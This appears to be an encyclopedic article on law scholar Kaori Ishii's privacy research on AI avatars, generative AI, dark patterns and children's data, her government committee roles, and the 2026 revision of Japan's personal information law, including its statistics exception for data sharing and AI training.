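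To make impersonation harder, she proposes that independent bodies certify the link between an avatar and its user. She also suggests registering avatars so that investigators can trace wrongdoers, and letting each person have several. These measures also create a privacy risk, because a register would link Kon to the teacher, who may want to hide that connection from her school. Ishii leaves open who would run the register and whether the law should make it compulsory.

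### AI avatars of celebrities

Ishii discussed AI avatars of celebrities in a March 2024 article in *Jurist*. Such an avatar deliberately resembles a real person, but software can make it speak and act without that person's involvement. Kon raises the question of whether a fox can count as a portrait, but this question does not arise for an avatar with a recognisable human face. The celebrity can therefore invoke the ordinary portrait right, as well as the right of publicity if someone exploits their fame.

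In 2012 the Supreme Court limited the publicity right to uses aimed solely at exploiting a celebrity's power to attract customers, such as merchandise and advertising. The pop duo Pink Lady lost that case because a magazine had used their photographs in a feature about dieting. In her 2023 article, Ishii cites the intellectual property scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno's view that a company infringes the right when it uses a performer's likeness to promote goods in a virtual shop, but that the answer is less clear for a fan who wears a favourite star's likeness as a hobby. A paid service offering conversations with an AI copy of a singer would be closer to the company's use, since the likeness is a large part of what it sells.

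Neither right fully covers what the avatar says. If an AI singer expresses invented political opinions, the public gets a false picture of the real singer, and Sogabe's theory addresses this harm. Ishii's Chuo profile also presents the legal protection of voices as an open question.

### Generative AI

In her profile, written when ChatGPT, Bing and Bard were the best-known generative AI services, Ishii says that providers should not obtain people's private secrets and have a responsibility to explain how they handle data. In January 2024 she published an article on generative AI and privacy in *Yuhikaku Law Journal*.

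Both demands go further than the text of the APPI. The Act has no category of secrets, and its nearest equivalent is sensitive personal information, such as illness, belief or a criminal record, which a firm generally needs consent to acquire. Someone's debts or love affairs fall outside that category, although most people would want to keep them private. The Act also requires a firm to notify people of its purpose or publish it, but not to explain how it trains a model. The idea of a secret is closer to Japanese privacy case law, in which courts since "After the Banquet" have considered whether a fact about someone's private life was already public. Ishii's position therefore fits her long-held view that data protection law should serve the right to privacy.

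The regulator, the PPC, took a narrower approach. Its *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023) accompanied a warning to OpenAI not to acquire sensitive personal information without consent unless an exception applied. The PPC also told the company to keep such information out of its training data as far as possible, to remove any it found, and to state in Japanese its purposes for using personal information.

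Kurita warns that applying such rules to the open web could be prohibitively expensive, because a developer that collects pages automatically would have to recognise sensitive information, identify the people concerned and ask each of them for consent. Kurita adds that letting people exclude particular information could make models less accurate. Ishii's standard would be even harder to automate, because secrecy depends on context. For example, a diagnosis in a leaked hospital file is still secret unless the patient has already published it, such as on a blog. The 2026 revision eases the consent rule for some AI development. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026) analyse this change from the developer's side in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*.

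Users can also send other people's information to an AI provider. A clinic that enters patient records into a chatbot may be passing personal data to a third party, which normally requires consent. In *生成AIと個人情報保護法*, Matsuo examines whether the "cloud exception" could apply. Under this exception, storing data with a cloud company does not count as a transfer if the company does not handle the personal data itself. Matsuo also considers running a model on the user's own computers and choosing a provider that keeps no data. The clinic can judge these options only if the provider explains what it does with the text it receives, so Ishii's second demand has a practical use here.

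### Competition, dark patterns, children and international cooperation

Ishii also studies problems that fall under several areas of law at once, and has published on the overlap between privacy and competition law since November 2019. For example, if a large technology company buys another firm and combines their customer data, customers may object to the new use, and competitors may be unable to match the resulting database. Her profile mentions the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms from combining personal data.

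In her earlier paper on data portability, Ishii wanted to keep competition policy out of data protection law. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case involving Meta that a competition authority may examine whether a dominant company has complied with the GDPR when deciding if it abused its position. The ruling does not directly contradict Ishii, who objected to duties to transfer data to rivals, but it allows a GDPR violation to support a competition case.

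In September 2024 she published an article on dark patterns, interface designs that lead consumers to act against their own interests. A website might display a large "accept" button for tracking and hide the option to refuse several pages away. According to her profile, California treats consent obtained through such designs as invalid, and the EU's Digital Services Act regulates them on online platforms. The Act's ban excludes practices the GDPR already covers, so the GDPR still governs much of the misleading consent. Japan's APPI prohibits firms from acquiring personal information by deceit or other improper means, but has no specific rule on interface design.

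Her July 2025 article on children's data compares Japan with Europe and the United States. American federal law generally requires parental consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13. Under the GDPR, children can consent to such services themselves from age 16, and member states can lower that age to 13. The APPI left the matter to official guidance until the 2026 revision added rules for children under 16. Age limits can also reduce privacy, because a service that needs to identify children may have to check the age of its adult users too.

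A month earlier, Ishii had contributed a 31-page chapter on national privacy laws and the prospects for international cooperation to a volume that Otonashi co-edited. According to her profile, she is interested in this subject because global companies need to move data across borders in a way people can trust. Countries have tried different ways to enable such transfers. Japan and the EU have recognised each other's data protection as adequate since January 2019, which encourages Japan to keep its law close to Europe's. Japan also belongs to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which certifies individual companies and leaves more room for national laws to differ.

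## Government committees and the 2026 revision of the privacy law

Ishii has advised government bodies for most of her academic career. In March 2008, while a lecturer at the Institute of Information Security, she joined a study group on information and communications law at the communications ministry's policy research institute. She has been a special research fellow of the ministry's institute since October 2009.

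Her later appointments extend well beyond privacy. The dates below come mainly from Chuo University's register, updated in November 2025. Appointments without an end date were still running then.

| Body | Role | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) | Expert member | From April or May 2023 | Specialist questions on personal information |
| PPC roundtable on personal information policy | Member | From April 2025 | General direction of policy |
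| Information and Communications Council, communications ministry | Member | From January 2021 | Telecommunications and broadcasting |
| Industrial Structure Council, economy ministry | Temporary member | September 2016 to September 2018; from December 2022 | Industrial policy |
| Statistics Commission, communications ministry | Temporary member | From July 2018 | Official statistics |
| Committee for evaluating new technologies, Cabinet Office | Member | From January or November 2021 | Trials of technology that existing rules obstruct |
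| Consumer Commission | Expert member | December 2023 to July 2025 | Consumer law |
| Fair Trade Commission study group | Member | September 2024 to July 2025 | Competition in smartphone software |
| Joint group of the education, health and economy ministries | Member | From June 2024 | Personal information in medical research |

The register gives May 2023 for the PPC post and January 2021 for the Cabinet Office committee. Chuo University's bilingual profile, *石井 夏生利 Kaori Ishii*, gives April 2023 and November 2021 instead.

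The profile's English text also mistranslates her title as "Commissioner" of the PPC. A chairperson and eight commissioners run the PPC, and the prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of parliament. An expert member (専門委員) is a part-time adviser who studies specialist questions for the commissioners and does not vote on their decisions.

Some of these bodies deal with the overlaps between fields of law that Ishii studies. The Fair Trade Commission's group prepared for a 2024 law on smartphone software. In December 2024, the Japan Association of New Economy, which represents internet businesses, told the group that two companies held almost all of the Japanese market for phone operating systems and app stores. The law lets such companies justify some restrictions on competitors as protection for users' information, so officials need to tell real privacy measures from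 excuses.

The public record rarely shows what she argued in these meetings. In January 2025 a member named Ishii joined by video a meeting of the Consumer Commission's panel on rethinking consumer law, according to *消費者法制度のパラダイムシフトに関する専門調査会（第17回）議事録* (2025). The minutes give only the surname, but the date fits her appointment. A summary of opinions from a 2020 Cabinet Secretariat panel on the privacy laws also includes the views of a member identified only as Ishii, who is probably but not certainly the same person. This member preferred to put certain public institutions entirely under private-sector rules, because dividing the rules by activity within one institution would make it less certain which rules applied.

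### The three-year review

The 2020 revision of the APPI requires the government to review the Act every three years. The PPC began the latest review in November 2023 and published an interim report in June 2024, which drew 2,448 comments from 1,731 organisations and individuals. One proposal was to fine companies that profit from breaking the Act. Shimpo notes in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* that business opposition to the fines made the review progress unevenly.

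Business groups also asked the PPC to settle what the Act was for before discussing particular rules. The PPC's staff therefore interviewed 11 experts and 17 organisations between 21 November and 5 December 2024. They interviewed Ishii and Masahiro Sogabe on 22 November and Ryoji Mori on 3 December. These three edited the commentary on the APPI.

The PPC's summary of the hearings is organised around four risks to individuals:

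- A firm may evaluate or sort people and treat them differently as a result.
- It may use their data to contact them directly, for example to sell them something.
- Other people may learn what someone wants to keep secret.
- People may be unable to control their own data as they wish.

Ishii had written about versions of all four risks, in work on profiling, targeted advertising, private secrets and control over one's own information. Most participants considered the risks connected and wanted a balanced response. Some argued that the Act should concentrate on the first three, which arise from how firms behave, and that the fourth is different because it concerns a person's right to decide. Another view was that evaluation and sorting are the main risk and the others are secondary. The summary does not attribute these opinions to anyone, so Ishii's own view cannot be identified from it. The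 PPC issued a separate record of the sessions, *個人情報保護法のいわゆる3年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた事務局ヒアリング議事概要*.

The disagreement over the fourth risk led to another over consent. One group saw consent as a way to keep firms in check, and therefore as unnecessary when the use of the data cannot directly affect the individual, as with statistics. Others saw consent as part of a person's right over their information, and some of them thought it should apply in principle even to harmless uses. The participants broadly agreed that individuals understand little of what firms do with their data and have little bargaining power. This weakens the argument for consent as a check on firms, but not the argument that consent is a right.

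Most participants who discussed generative AI thought individuals did not need a say over AI training on their information, because a model turns the data into numerical parameters. An AI specialist added that one person's refusal would barely change a model, while finding and deleting everything about that person from the training data would be extremely hard. The specialist thought controlling the model's output was more practical. A minority still wanted individuals to have a say.

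On enforcement, participants valued voluntary measures by companies but also wanted the PPC to act against practices that put people's rights at risk. Some recommended legal action by consumer groups, and the summary suggests the PPC may need more capacity.

The PPC then proposed dropping the consent requirement for general statistical analysis, including AI development that counts as statistical analysis. By 16 April 2025, eight experts, including Ishii, and 22 organisations had sent written opinions on the next stage of the review. The published summary does not attribute opinions to individual authors. The Japan Association of New Economy, which publishes its own submissions, supported wider use of data but asked the PPC to study business practice before tightening any rules. It also wanted to test the proposed exception against real cases, because the wording would determine whether companies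 could use the exception.

The PPC set out its final policy in January 2026, and the cabinet sent a bill to parliament on 7 April. The lower house passed it on 26 May and the upper house on 10 July.

### How the statistics exception works

In defined circumstances, the statistics exception lifts the APPI's requirements to get consent before acquiring sensitive personal information or giving personal data to a third party. For example, three hospitals might want to share patient records with a software company that would look for drug combinations that tend to precede kidney damage.

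The company's work must meet the legal definition of making statistics, which requires analysing a large body of information to find trends or general characteristics. The result must not be information about an individual. A table of kidney damage rates would qualify, but a risk score for each patient would not. The PPC will also issue rules limiting the exception to work unlikely to harm people's rights.

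The hospitals and the company must then publish their names and a description of the work. They must also agree in writing that they are sharing the data under the exception. The hospitals may send only what the work requires. According to the PPC's outline of October 2026, they must leave out high-risk data that the company does not need, unless removing it is technically difficult.

Once the company has the records, it must keep the public notice accurate and use the data only for the work described there. It cannot pass the records on under the same exception. It must also protect them, prevent anyone from reconstructing the original data, and delete what it no longer needs. A foreign company can receive the records only if its systems meet Japanese standards. Nobody has to ask patients beforehand, but patients can complain and, under certain conditions, demand that the hospitals stop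 sharing their data.

The hospitals could already hire the company as a contractor without asking patients, but a contractor may not use the records for its own purposes. The revised Act imposes this limit directly on the contractor, whereas the existing text relies mainly on the client to supervise the contractor. Miyake & Partners' *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026), a law firm's guide to the revision, therefore advises businesses to consider first whether an ordinary contract is enough. The exception is more useful when the company wants to combine data from several sources or build a product of its own.

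Another part of the exception covers sensitive information that is already public when it is collected. An AI developer could collect a web page on which someone describes their illness, provided that it publishes its plans first and uses the page only for qualifying work. The hospitals in the example don't have to meet the requirement that the information be public, so they could share medical histories that have never been published.

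The exception does not automatically cover AI development. Miyake & Partners expect it to cover the initial training of a general language model, which learns common patterns from a large amount of text. Scoring individual job applicants would normally fall outside it, and so might adjusting a model to one person's preferences or entering someone's records to get an answer about them. A company could therefore train a model lawfully under the exception and still need another legal basis to use it on a particular person.

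In October 2026 the PPC was still drafting the detailed rules, including which kinds of AI development qualify and what companies must publish. The exception takes effect on a date the government will choose, no later than 16 July 2028.

### Fines and rules for children

The revision introduces administrative fines for certain serious breaches that affect more than 1,000 people. The fines apply to obtaining personal information by deceit, unlawfully sharing personal data without consent, and supplying information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts. They also apply to abuse of the statistics exception, for example if the software company sells the hospital records instead of analysing them. A company that took reasonable care to prevent the breach does not have to pay.

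The government told parliament that a hospital could be liable if it simply accepted a recipient company's assurances. In practice, the hospital would need to check the company's plans and systems before sharing anything, and keep a record of the check.

Japan's fine is based on what the company gained from the breach, whereas regulators under the GDPR can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. A fine that only takes back the profit is a weak deterrent if the regulator misses many breaches. However, Japan will fine repeat offenders more, and companies that report themselves less.

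These fines do not apply to poor security alone, so a company that failed to protect its customer records as Benesse did in 2014 would not be fined for that failure. The person who stole the records would face up to two years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen, a heavier criminal penalty than before. Parliament also left out a system that would have let consumer groups seek injunctions and compensation. The government called the new fines a "small start" and promised to examine their scope in the next three-year review.

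For children under 16, a parent or other legal representative will generally give consent, receive notices and make requests. Firms must give priority to the child's best interests. The child's side can also demand that a firm stop using the child's data even if the firm has broken no rule, unless a statutory exception applies. The government chose 16 partly because it is the age at which witnesses take an oath in civil trials, and partly to fit the GDPR's age rule. Lawmakers pointed out that an abusive parent could still consent on a child's behalf, and the government confirmed that this is possible unless a family court has removed or suspended the parent's authority.

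The revision also addresses a doubt Ishii raised in 2012 about data that does not identify anyone. The revision covers information that a firm can use to reach a person, such as a telephone number or an online identifier, even if the firm does not know who the person is. Firms may not obtain this information by deceit or use it in ways likely to encourage unlawful or improper acts. Most of the APPI's other duties, including the general rule on consent for sharing, still do not apply to it.

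Profiling received less attention in the new law than in the hearings, where many participants wanted some form of regulation. Companies cannot use the statistics exception to create individual profiles, but the revision adds no general restriction on profiling with data they already hold lawfully. The next review is expected to consider profiling too.

### The dispute over the exception

The government argues for the exception on the grounds that researchers and companies increasingly need to combine data from several organisations, and that statistics no longer linked to individuals are unlikely to harm those people. Most participants who discussed AI training in the 2024 hearings had accepted similar reasoning. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a Kyoto University law professor, supported the bill as a witness before an upper house committee on 19 June 2026, but said that sharing data depends on trust.

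The objections mostly concern how organisations handle the data before turning it into statistics. On 12 May the government acknowledged in the lower house that organisations could share unpublished medical histories, including patients' names, without consent. It declined to require every provider to remove names or sensitive details first, because much of the data is unstructured text and the work would burden hospitals. But it said a provider would break the law by carelessly including names that were clearly unnecessary and easy to remove.

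The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper reported the strongest criticism from the June hearing. The secretary general of Consumers Japan, a federation of consumer groups, said the bill weakened the principle of consent and seriously damaged the protection of individual rights. Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital, saw no benefit in the exception and said his hospital would be too afraid to provide patient data. He also warned that it could make patients and foreign research institutions trust Japanese hospitals less.

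According to the newspaper, Kuroda said that the exception carried no duty to protect the data against leaks. This overstates the gap, since the revised Act applies the ordinary security duties to whoever receives the records. But his concern has some basis, because a hospital sharing data under the exception does not have to supervise the recipient as it would a contractor, and the new fines do not cover security failures.

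Opposition members proposed an amendment to exclude sensitive personal information from the exception, but the upper house committee rejected it on 8 July. The change would have addressed much of the criticism but made the exception far less useful for medical research.

Both houses attached resolutions to the bill. The lower house asked the government not to interpret the exception so narrowly that it has little practical effect. The upper house asked the government to interpret it appropriately and to consider the risk that AI models may identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so the assumption that its parameters no longer relate to anyone needs testing. The upper house also wanted the PPC to prioritize supervising companies that use sensitive information under the exception.

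No published comment by Ishii on the exception is known, though Chuo University's list of her publications dates from five months before the bill. Her earlier statement that generative AI providers should not obtain private secrets is hard to reconcile with letting a hospital send named medical histories to an AI developer. But she was discussing AI services in general, before the government had proposed these safeguards, so her statement does not establish that she opposes the exception.

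The upper house asked the government to clarify how the exception fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality and the ethical guidelines for medical research. Ishii joined a joint ministry group on personal information in medical research in 2024, and the group deals with this question. The exception removes a consent requirement from the APPI but does not release doctors from duties under other laws. If those duties still prevent them from sharing identifiable records, hospitals may use the exception much less than either side in parliament expected.
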